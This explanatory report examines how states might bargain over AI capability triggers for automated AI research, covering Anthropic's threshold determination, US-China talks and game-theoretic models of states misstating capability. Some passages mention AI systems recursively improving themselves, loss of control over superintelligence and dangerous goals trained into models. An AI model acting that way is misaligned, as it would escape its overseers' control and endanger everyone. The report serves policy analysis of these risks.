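# Bargaining over AI capability triggers when states hide what their systems can do

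## What an AI capability trigger is and where negotiations stand

An AI capability trigger is an agreed level of AI capability or automation at which obligations start to bind. Below that level, a state or company can develop AI as it likes. Once its systems reach it, the state or company must tell the other side, let inspectors in, cap the computing power it uses for certain work, or stop. Arms control treaties mostly limit things that inspectors can count, such as missiles, whereas a capability trigger depends on what software can do. The state that holds the software is much better placed than anyone else to find that out.

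The triggers concern AI research automation, meaning AI systems doing AI research and development work that people did before. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines the term more broadly as any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field. Leading laboratories already meet the broad definition. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The extreme of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point.

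If AI speeds up AI research, the better systems that result may speed it up again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, treats AI research as a danger in itself because rapid gains there could quickly bring on every other threat in the policy, including chemical and biological weapons. The experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about how likely this runaway acceleration is, but they thought it could cause major strategic surprise and was worth preparing for now.

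That disagreement is a large part of the case for limits that start only at a stated level. Those who doubt that AI will ever run its own research give up little by promising to slow down if it does, and those who expect it soon get a commitment to slow down. Both keep the benefits of AI in the meantime. Anthropic has argued for something similar. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wants laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors. The drawback of waiting is that the parties must recognise when the level has been reached and agree beforehand on how to do so, while neither knows exactly how capable the other's systems are.

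### Three ways to set the level

No government has published a trigger for AI research automation, so the three forms below are hypothetical. Where possible, they are based on measures that companies and evaluators already use.

The most literal trigger is a share, with obligations beginning when AI systems do, say, half of a country's AI research. One of the two tests in Anthropic's policy sets the share at the maximum. It is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. To honour a share trigger, a state would have to make its laboratories log which pieces of research people did and which AI systems did, add up the logs across companies, and report the total. Negotiators would first have to choose a unit. At a company where people still decide which experiments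 to run, AI's share is very high if measured in lines of code and much lower if measured in those decisions. When the total reached half, the state would have to hold it there, perhaps by requiring people to design and approve experiments, or by capping the computing power that laboratories give to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's test concerns what its models *could* do. If a trigger counted only work done, a state could keep capable systems idle, stay within the rules, and pass the level whenever it chose.

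A speed-up trigger measures how fast AI improves, regardless of who does the work. Anthropic's other test is of this kind. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

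"Double" here means that two ordinary years of progress happen in one. If the computing power for training grows threefold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the rate would then bring a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. This is different from researchers getting twice as much done, since twice the input to research need not yield twice the progress. An earlier version of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that the language could be clearer, and Anthropic (2026) recorded in its change log that it reworded the threshold in April to rule out the reading about researchers' productivity. Since one company had to reword a sentence about its own work within weeks, two governments drafting in two languages should expect to need several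 revisions.

Under a speed-up trigger, a state would have to agree with its rival on the baseline years, open enough of its records to show how fast its models improved then and how fast they improve now, and repeat the process for each new generation of models. If the pace had doubled, the state would have to slow down, most simply by cutting the computing power for large training runs or automated research until the measured pace fell. An obvious defence would be that the extra speed came from new chips and new staff.

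A score would be easier to administer. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests to place models on a single scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on an outside assessment of Anthropic, put the company's recent progress on that index at about twice its pace before October 2025. No state has proposed the ECI as a treaty measure, but two states could set a threshold on a similar scale. Each would have to submit every new model to the agreed tests before using it. If a model crossed the threshold, the state would have to keep it out of AI research or refrain from training a larger one. Testers would need access to the model but not to the laboratory's records. But a test score is only a proxy for automation, because two laboratories with equally good models may automate very different amounts of their research.

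Whichever measure they choose, the parties must also decide whom the trigger binds. It could bind each state only when that state's own systems reach the threshold, so the leader would stop first and the rival may use the time to catch up. Or it could bind both states as soon as either reaches the threshold, so the state that is behind would have to stop before catching up. The same threshold therefore creates two different bargains, and how much each benefits a state depends on how far ahead or behind it is.

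### Anthropic's threshold and the November determination

Anthropic has decided that it has met its own capability trigger. The decision appears in the filings for its public share offering, where the wording changed over two weeks. In the original prospectus of October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that it had already missed one in this way. In that amended version, it also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on November 10, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models.

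These quotations come from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as its second author. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) separately quotes the "may imminently meet" passage. This report relies on Zinner's article for the wording of the November 10 amendment.

The day before that amendment, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes its tests of the model. In the passage Zinner quotes, the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thought instead that Anthropic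 should have declared the threshold crossed.

The two documents can both be right, because the system card is about one model and the determination is about where the company's research is heading. The phrase "observe or expect" in the policy connects them. A finished model's test scores arrive after the research that produced it, so a company that waited for scores to prove an acceleration would always learn of it late. Allowing expectations solves that problem, but nobody outside the company can check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it. Even METR, which had unusually deep access, could publish only part of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

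Anthropic does not have to stop now that it has met its threshold. Under its policy, the company plans at this level to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats, assess its models' behaviour systematically, improve its own attempts to break its safeguards, and report on all this, subject to outside review. According to Zinner, it is still "evaluating the implications" of the determination. On November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing releases is not the same as pausing research, which is what the threshold concerns.

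Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a binary trigger under which the company would stop training a model at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped the trigger partly because, one executive said, unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the current policy, if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore now separates the measures it plans to take regardless from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it promises to follow the second group only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

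The industry-wide recommendations for automated research are an example of what heavier obligations might contain. A developer would have to make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not cause catastrophe by stealing its models, that insiders up to the chief executive could not misuse them, and that nobody had trained dangerous goals into them, by design or by accident. Anthropic would base the security requirement on the strongest plausible attackers *outside* a credible safety regime, so parties inside it would not have to treat one another as threats to their models. Joining would make compliance easier, provided that each party could believe the others.

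### Where governments stand

Some of the pressure on governments has come from inside the AI companies. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a request for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories feared that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. In the passages that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not think the necessary tools existed yet.

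The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, breaks the statement into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace that automation is a good way to deal with those risks. A reader can doubt the first claim and still accept the third, because an option that turns out to be unnecessary wastes only the effort of building it. Conditional limits in general are attractive for the same reason. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures.

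After President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two heads of state had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander advised against asking much of the dialogue. They had in mind a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. They proposed a modest exchange of technical practice, with no negotiations, nothing resembling arms control, and no discussion of export controls. Their plan excludes negotiating a trigger, but officials who had spent a year comparing tests for AI failures would be better prepared to negotiate one later.

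In September the two presidents went further and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. There Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's objection does not exclude a trigger between two states, which is not a global rule, but it is hardly encouraging. The leaders also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Chips matter to any later bargain because the supply of computing power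 partly determines how fast each side could advance without one.

As of early December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue and an agreement on a channel. Neither has published a trigger or a threshold for how serious an AI incident must be before one side has to tell the other, so each judges for itself which incidents to report.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

If talks about a trigger begin, each side will compare every proposal with the no-agreement outcome, which is what it expects if talks fail. Here that is an unrestrained race, possibly with sabotage or force. Such a race is expensive and dangerous for everybody, so there should be some deal that both sides prefer to it. The set of such deals is the bargaining range. The political scientist James Fearon started from the same puzzle about war in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War destroys things that both sides value,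 so why don't rational states agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the destruction?

Fearon gave two main answers. First, each side has private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, so they may miss an available deal. Second, even when everyone is fully informed, a deal may fail because one party would later gain by breaking it. Fearon also considered disputes over things the parties cannot divide, but gave them less weight.

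In a hypothetical example, two states are discussing a trigger that would apply when AI systems do 50 percent of a state's AI research. The first state knows its own position but not its rival's. The rival's AI systems do either 20 percent of its research, which would make it "behind", or 45 percent, which would make it "close".

Only the rival knows whether it is behind or close, and that knowledge is its *private information*. Private information can also concern willingness to bear costs, such as how long a government would tolerate a race that was hurting its economy. A *type* is one possible version of a party's private information, so "behind" and "close" are the rival's possible types. The first state has to make an offer without knowing which type it faces.

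A government could ask its rival how close it is to the trigger, but an assurance from the rival's foreign ministry that its laboratories are years away is *cheap talk*: the ministry loses nothing by giving it, nobody can check it, and no court would punish the government if it were false. Anthropic's statement to investors is different, because a company can be sued for misleading buyers of its shares in a prospectus. Investors seldom sue a company for warning them too much, however, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to discourage exaggerated warnings.

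A *commitment problem* would remain even if every laboratory disclosed what its systems can do. Suppose both states can see that the leader will reach the trigger first and slow down, and that the rival will catch up a year later. The rival promises to observe the trigger too. Once it has caught up, however, it might do better by breaking the promise and pulling ahead, and nobody could force it to comply. The leader foresees this and refuses to sign, even though neither side has hidden or misread anything. Better information can save a deal that would fail because of private information, but it does little to solve a commitment problem unless it also gives the leader time to respond to a breach or a way to punish it.

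Economists and political scientists have studied these ideas for decades but have published very little about AI triggers. No government has published a bargaining model of one, and few scholars have. Unless a claim about how two states would bargain over a trigger has a named source, it is therefore an inference from results about other bargains, especially those over war. Such an inference holds only to the extent that a race in AI research resembles the conflicts that Fearon and others modeled.

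## Setting out the bargain and finding whether a deal exists

A negotiator who suspects a rival of bluffing should first check that a deal is possible. If it isn't, talks would fail even if both sides told the truth. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the costs of fighting almost always leave room for a deal, although many scholars had assumed that two states could both expect more from war than from any settlement.

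### Fearon's bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost, so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The general version uses the same arithmetic for two states, A and B. A's share of whatever they dispute is x, from 0 to 1, and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, in the same units as x.

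- A expects p − a from fighting, so it prefers any deal in which x is more than p − a.
- B expects 1 − p − b from fighting, so it prefers any deal in which 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b. That is the same as x being less than p + b.

Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − a and p + b to fighting. In the $100 example, p is 0.5 and each cost is 0.2, so the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

The range has width a + b, the sum of the costs, whatever the value of p. The balance of strength affects only where the range lies. A weak state therefore has as much room for a deal as a strong one, though on worse terms.

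Fearon measures the costs relative to the stakes. If two states have little to gain from beating each other, a and b are large even when a war would do little damage. If the prize is big enough, a and b are small even when the contest would be very destructive. The bargaining range would therefore be narrower if the winner of an AI race stood to gain enormously.

### What the argument assumes

Fearon's proof needs three assumptions, none of which he thought particularly strong. One is that there is a true probability of A winning, even if the states estimate it differently. Large differences can keep them from seeing the range of deals that both would prefer to fighting. If both players in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy them both. Smaller differences may still allow a deal. Suppose A estimates its chance of winning at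 0.7 and B estimates its own at 0.6. These add up to 1.3, which exceeds 1 by 0.3, so they can find a deal only if a + b is more than 0.3. Fearon held that strictly rational states would disagree like this only if they had different information, which is how private information enters the theory.

Another assumption is that neither state likes to gamble. Both must value a sure half share at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If they value the half share more, a bargaining range exists even when fighting costs nothing. Aarne and Petrie (2025) assume such preferences in *Part III* of a report on AI chips that could prove how they had been used. In their model, winning an AI race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power. An even chance of winning is then worth at most 0.75, so a state should prefer the balance, worth 1, even to a free and safe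 race. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that the United States and China should be less willing to race as the finish approaches if they are near parity and afraid of losing. The assumption would not hold for a government whose leader cared only about outright victory. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and suggests Hitler as a possible case.

Finally, the states must be able to divide the issue finely enough to reach a point inside the range. Fearon thought they usually could, since they can add money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France, or link the dispute to another one. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have used them to allocate construction contracts. He suspected that when states fail to divide an issue, domestic politics is usually the reason. Two princes could in principle have taken turns on the Spanish throne in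 1870, but nobody at home would have accepted it.

### From war to a capability trigger

Fearon wrote about war, so applying his bargaining range to an AI trigger is an inference from his result. A related paper, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), adapts games by Fearon and the political scientist Robert Powell to a state that wants to show it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. It acknowledges that the original games leave out some characteristic features of AI competition.

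For a trigger, the no-agreement outcome is an unrestrained race, and p is A's chance of winning it, that is, of being first to develop AI powerful enough to bring a lasting advantage. Nobody can work out p from the present gap between the two sides. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but that lead could be decisive or nearly worthless. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the value of a lead depends on how well states understand what it takes to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. The leader can be confident of winning if states know what it takes, but even a large lead leaves the result open if they don't.

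The share x is harder to translate, because a trigger does not divide territory. It represents the value to A of the whole package, on a scale from 0 for losing the race to 1 for winning it. If A is ahead, x is high under a trigger that binds both states at once and lower under one that binds each separately, though setting the second kind at a higher capability level would give A longer to use its lead. The share also depends on the obligations, since an equal cap on computing power takes more from the state that has more of it. Side payments can adjust x without changing the trigger. For example, A might relax its export controls on chips, or B might make concessions on trade.

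Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer concessions if the leader found an equal agreement unattractive. With their figures, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe values the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08. An equal agreement is worth 1, so the laggard would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08.

The package should also include inspection, but this can burden both sides through expense or exposed secrets. If the burden on each side is k, the range shrinks at both ends, to between p − a + k and p + b − k. If inspection burdened the two sides as much as the race would, they would have nothing to agree on.

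The costs a and b are everything a state would lose by racing instead of signing. They include the money spent on the race and, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out, the better uses a country could have made of its AI resources. They also include two dangers that *Information Hazards in AI Races* distinguishes: a rival may attack to stop a state from pulling ahead, and the development work may cause an accident that harms others. Losing control of an AI system is one such accident, and each side's costs include its own share of that risk.

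In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assigns values to these costs in a model of a pause between a leading and a following country. In the model, a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 10 percent for a mutual pause. Each country gains 1.5 units from pausing, 0.9 from the lower risk and 0.6 from money saved. Because Gan gives each country half of the strategic control whether they race or pause, he compares the race with only one deal. In Fearon's notation, this is the deal where x equals p, which lies inside the bargaining range whenever both countries' costs are positive.

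In the same example from Gan, survival is worth 1 to a country and full control another 4. A country that pauses and gets a share x of the control has a payoff of 0.9 × (1 + 4x) − 0.2, compared with 1.0 from racing, so it gains from pausing if x is more than about 0.08. The other country has identical payoffs, so both gain if x is between about 0.08 and 0.92, before either pays for monitoring. This range is very wide, but Gan chose the values for illustration and notes that no evidence guides those for survival and control.

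### The running example in numbers

We can now assign illustrative numbers to the hypothetical talks about a 50 percent trigger. A is the leader, and its rival, B, is either behind or close. Each side loses 0.1 by racing, far less than in Gan's example.

If B is behind, A wins the race with probability 0.8. A then rejects any x below 0.7, and B rejects any x above 0.9. If B is close, A's chance of winning falls to 0.5, and the acceptable range is 0.4 to 0.6. A deal exists in both cases. If B is behind, x = 0.8 would work, perhaps through a trigger that stops both states together and preserves A's lead. If B is close, x = 0.5 would work, perhaps through the same trigger plus a generous supply of chips for B.

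No single x lies in both ranges. A close rival would refuse x = 0.8 and race. A rival that is behind would accept x = 0.5, but A would have done better to race, which is worth 0.7 to it. A therefore needs to know which kind of rival B is, and B has reasons to hide this.

Higher costs can remove the difficulty, because the ranges overlap once the two sides' costs add up to more than 0.3, the difference between the two values of p.

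| Cost of racing to each side | Range if B is behind | Range if B is close | Deals in both ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60 | None |
| 0.15 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.35 to 0.65 | None (the ranges only touch) |
| 0.20 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

When the costs double to 0.2, A can offer 0.65 and both types of B would rather accept than race. A no longer needs to find out how capable B is to reach a deal, although it might still want to, since a rival that is behind would accept worse terms. Secrecy is therefore less of an obstacle to agreement when the two sides have more to lose from a race.

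### Where the comparison with war is weak

Triggers are hard to adjust in small amounts. Inspectors are either in the building or not, and a treaty may have only a few workable thresholds. Suppose B is close and the only available packages are worth 0.35 and 0.65 to A. Both fall outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6, so the talks fail unless someone adds a payment. A concession by A worth 0.1 would lower the second package to 0.55, which is within the range. Some terms are easier to adjust than a trigger. Finke describes a limit on training compute that rises in gradual steps, and negotiators could haggle over the size and timing of each one.

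A race can also end in more ways than victory or defeat. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the country that comes second a positive payoff too, because it can adopt the technology later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the winner-takes-all picture, arguing that several catastrophic risks, including misuse, would remain after somebody had won and kept the AI under control. Intermediate results are fairly easy to include. If A has a 50 percent chance of taking everything, a 30 percent chance of an even split and a 20 percent chance of getting nothing, a risk-neutral A can treat p as its expected share, 0.65.

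What the loser keeps matters more, because Fearon's costs are relative to the difference between winning and losing. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0 and racing costs 10, so the relative cost is 0.1. If the loser would instead keep 50, the difference is only 50 and the relative cost doubles to 0.2, as in the last row of the table, with no change in the danger or the expense. Fearon has given a reason to think the loser would keep a lot. According to the editors' summary of his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he doubts that advanced AI would end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. On this view, even a state with a massive lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, and governments believe it, the range for a trigger is wider than it would be if the winner gained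 total dominance.

A more serious difference is that a race produces things that states want. Wars destroy, so Fearon could safely assume that fighting had a positive cost for both sides. An AI race may bring new medicines and economic growth sooner than an agreement would, and a state should subtract the value of getting them early from its cost of racing. If racing costs A 0.1 but getting these benefits early is worth 0.25 to it, A's net cost is −0.15. A then demands more than p + 0.15, while B will concede no more than p + 0.1, so no deal exists. A capability trigger reduces this problem compared with an immediate pause, because the benefits keep coming until AI reaches the agreed level. The problem doesn't disappear, because the benefits that a state gives up after that point may be the largest.

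Losing control of a superintelligence would also be a catastrophe for both sides, whoever wins the race. Roussel and colleagues treat it as a harm that can be larger than the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie treat it as exactly as bad as losing the race, but admit that this is unrealistic, since a state would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. In either case, the danger is not a fixed cost like the $20 in Fearon's example.

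Suppose that a deal would remove a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, that racing has no other downside, and that each side values a catastrophe at −0.5, which is worse than losing. If p is 0.5, each side expects 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.4, from racing. The danger lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.1, as in the running example. If p is 0.8, A expects 0.67 and B expects 0.13. The danger now lowers A's payoff by 0.13 and B's by only 0.07, because A would probably have won. The range moves slightly in B's favour, to between 0.67 and 0.87, and keeps its width. The running example ignores this shift and keeps both reductions at 0.1.

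A shared danger gives states a reason to make a deal only if the deal would remove that danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models states that are already racing and must decide when to deploy their systems. If one state waits, its rival can still deploy, and the same catastrophe may follow. Because the danger is present whether or not the state waits, a bigger catastrophe does not deter it from deploying. Abraham and colleagues instead model the decision before a race and find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

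The results differ mainly because holding back removes more of the danger in one setting than in the other. If a trigger really stops both sides, it removes the danger, so a greater danger widens the range of deals both would accept. If the rival would carry on in secret, or a third country would carry on openly, much of the danger would remain under the agreement, and that part would give neither side a reason to agree.

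### Disagreement about the common danger

Two governments can agree about who would win a race and still disagree about how likely it is to end in disaster. Abraham and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both sides perceive the risks alike. Yet even analysts who model these races disagree about the risks. Aarne and Petrie take a 10 percent risk of catastrophe as a reasonable minimum, while Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent. Both cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, apparently the same one. Gan assumes that a pause would cut the risk by 30 percentage points.

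Even the smaller of these differences can determine whether a deal suits both types of B. If catastrophe is again worth −0.5 and a deal removes all the danger, the ranges for the two types do not overlap at a risk of 10 percent. At 15 percent, A would accept anything above 0.605 from a rival that is behind, and a close rival would accept anything below 0.65, so a deal between these values would suit both types.

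When the governments disagree about the danger, the terms shift in favour of the less worried side. If two close rivals (p = 0.5) both put the danger at 10 percent, the range of acceptable deals runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If B then lowers its estimate to 2 percent, it will concede no more than 0.52, so only the deals that are better for B remain. If B instead raises its estimate to 30 percent, it will accept anything up to 0.8. This doubles the width of the original range and makes agreement easier to reach, but all the added deals are worse for B than the old ones.

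Disagreement about the danger does less damage than disagreement about who would win. Overconfidence on both sides about winning can leave no deal that both states would accept. When they disagree about the danger, an acceptable deal still exists as long as each thinks racing would harm it on balance. However, the range of acceptable deals may be so narrow that a trigger that can be set only at certain levels falls outside it.

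Finke cites the governments that accepted unprecedented outside control by letting international inspectors into their nuclear facilities, because they thought nuclear war an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that states negotiating limits on AI would regard its risks as comparable to those of nuclear war in the 1960s. If only one of them did, it would have to make most of the concessions and would have good reason to hide how worried it was.

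## Working out which way each side would lie about its capability

A state that hides its capability risks a race that a deal could have prevented, because its rival may demand more than the state can accept. Both could gain by sharing what they know before they bargain. Fearon therefore thought that private information could not explain war by itself, since something must also stop states from sharing it. He argued that states want to avoid a fight but also want the best terms they can get, and they can sometimes get better terms by lying.

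### Why talk alone doesn't help

Suppose A knows B's type and makes one offer, which B can only accept or refuse. A will demand the most B would accept, which is x = 0.9 if B is behind and x = 0.6 if B is close. B keeps 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so when B is behind, it would gain 0.3 by convincing A that it is close.

Now suppose A doesn't know B's type, but B can make an announcement first. If A took announcements at face value, it would demand 0.6 from a rival that called itself close and 0.9 from one that admitted to being behind. Both types would then call themselves close, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proved more generally that unless A picks its demands at random, cheap talk changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. He gives the example of 1914, when German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Honest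 answers might have prevented the war, but only if Germany could have believed them.

A close rival that tells the truth is therefore no more credible for it, and in this example A bears the loss. If A demands 0.9 from a close B, B refuses, and A gets 0.4 from the race instead of the 0.6 it could have had from a deal. B loses nothing, because A makes the final offer and the deal that gives A 0.6 is worth 0.4 to B, the same as the race. If the two would otherwise have settled in the middle of the range, at x = 0.5, the race leaves each of them 0.1 worse off. Either way, A has at least as much reason as B to want claims that A can check.

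Fearon notes that talk can still matter if states meet in similar situations so often that a reputation for honesty is worth protecting. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010), Trager found that states bargaining over two issues at once can send costless signals that greatly change what others believe. A threat over one issue is most convincing when its target cares a lot about that issue and is not weak on the other, presumably because a bluffer would have chosen an issue on which the target was more likely to give way. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Trager also found that cheap talk between adversaries can affect how they see each other's intentions. The United States and China are arguing about chips and export controls as well as AI safety, so their statements may be more informative than Fearon's one-issue model allows.

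### Why a state might play down its capability

In the usual account, such as Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?*, weak states are the ones that bluff. Strong states can also have a reason to lie. Fearon mentions that a state may hide its strength if revealing it would make the state vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models how a state might pretend to be weak, prompted by China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American forces from taking all of North Korea, and a large, visible Chinese army might have persuaded them to stop. Instead, China moved more than 300,000 troops in secretly, with orders to stand still whenever an aircraft appeared. American commanders thought they faced no more than about 70,000. They launched a final offensive on November 24, and a Chinese counter-attack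 defeated it. Secrecy let China surprise the Americans, but it also meant that China's earlier warnings had no visible force behind them.

In the model, a state that is either strong or weak makes a demand, and its opponent accepts or rejects it. An opponent that rejects the demand can pay to arm before the fighting starts, but this is worth the cost only against a strong state. A strong state can reveal its strength by making a large demand, which may bring better terms, but an opponent that rejects this demand will also arm. So a strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one, giving up part of what it could have won in the talks so that its enemy will be unprepared if they fail. An opponent therefore cannot safely infer weakness from a modest demand.

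In an AI race, the equivalent of arming would be a crash programme, in which A puts more money and computing power into research or tightens its export controls. A might also sabotage B's data centres. If B is close to the capability and expects the talks to fail, it would prefer A to think it is harmless. Fear of sabotage gives B another reason to hide its progress, since A could strike during the talks.

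Slantchev also worked out when such feints are likely. The opponent arms if it thinks the probability that it faces a strong state is above (k − w)/(s − w), where k is its cost of arming, and w and s are the amounts by which arming raises its chance of winning against a weak and a strong state. Suppose a crash programme costs A 0.10 and raises its chance of winning by 0.05 if B is behind and by 0.25 if B is close. A will start the programme if it thinks the probability that B is close is above 0.25. If the programme would instead raise A's chance against a close rival by 0.45, the threshold falls to 0.125. Fooling A would then be worth more to B, but B is less likely to try, because A would arm on weaker suspicion. A higher cost of arming raises the threshold and makes feints more likely.

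A trigger gives states a reason to understate their capability that is absent from Slantchev's model. If obligations start at 50 percent and depend on what each state reports, a state at 50 percent can avoid them by reporting 40.

### How the direction depends on the situation

A claim about capability mainly affects a treaty's terms before it is signed, and mainly affects when the obligations start afterwards. The table applies this to leaders and followers under the two kinds of trigger. The entries are inferences from the theory, and they leave out the fear of sabotage or of a rival's crash programme, which would push every party towards understating its capability.

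| Party | Trigger binds | Stage | Likely lie | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Each side separately | Before signature | Either | A bigger lead wins better terms, but a higher level brings its own obligations sooner |
| Leader | Each side separately | After signature | Understate | Its obligations start later |
| Leader | Both sides at once | Before signature | Overstate | A bigger lead wins better terms |
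| Leader | Both sides at once | After signature | Overstate if the rival is catching up, understate if the lead is growing | Its report decides when both sides stop |
| Follower | Each side separately | Before signature | Overstate, unless this brings its obligations much closer | It gets better terms by passing for close |
| Follower | Each side separately | After signature | Understate | It can keep catching up after the leader has stopped |
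| Follower | Both sides at once | Before signature | Overstate | It gets better terms, and the leader will probably set off the trigger first anyway |
| Follower | Both sides at once | After signature | Little reason to lie, unless it is about to reach the level first; then understate | Its report matters only if it gets there before the leader |

A follower under a trigger that binds each side separately may want to overstate its capability during the talks and understate it after signing. A negotiator should therefore keep a record of what the other side claims. If a state puts its capability at 45 percent during the talks and at 30 percent a year later, at least one of the figures is probably false.

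### When the two temptations cancel

Sometimes a single claim both wins better terms and brings the obligations forward. Economists call such opposing pulls countervailing incentives, following Lewis and Sappington's *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (1989). *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) defines them as present when a party's wish to overstate or understate its position depends on what that position truly is.

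Lewis and Sappington studied a regulator that cannot see a firm's costs, in a setting where firms with a higher cost per unit have lower fixed costs, such as the cost of the plant. A firm that claims a high cost per unit can justify a higher price, but it also implies that its fixed costs are low and need less compensation. Firms with a low cost per unit mostly want to overstate it, and firms with a high one mostly want to understate it. For some firm in between, the two incentives balance, and it gains nothing from hiding its costs. Aguirre and Beitia proved, under fairly general conditions, that incentives are countervailing exactly when such a balance point exists among the possible types. They find it by working out what the regulator would do if it knew everything.

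To show the same effect in the running example, suppose also that obligations start on the date when B says it will reach 50 percent. The true date is 4 months away for a close rival and 24 months away for one that is behind, so a lie moves the start by 20 months. Let each month of obligations reduce B's payoff by c, and let the shares of 0.1 and 0.4 be what each type gets if obligations start on the honest date.

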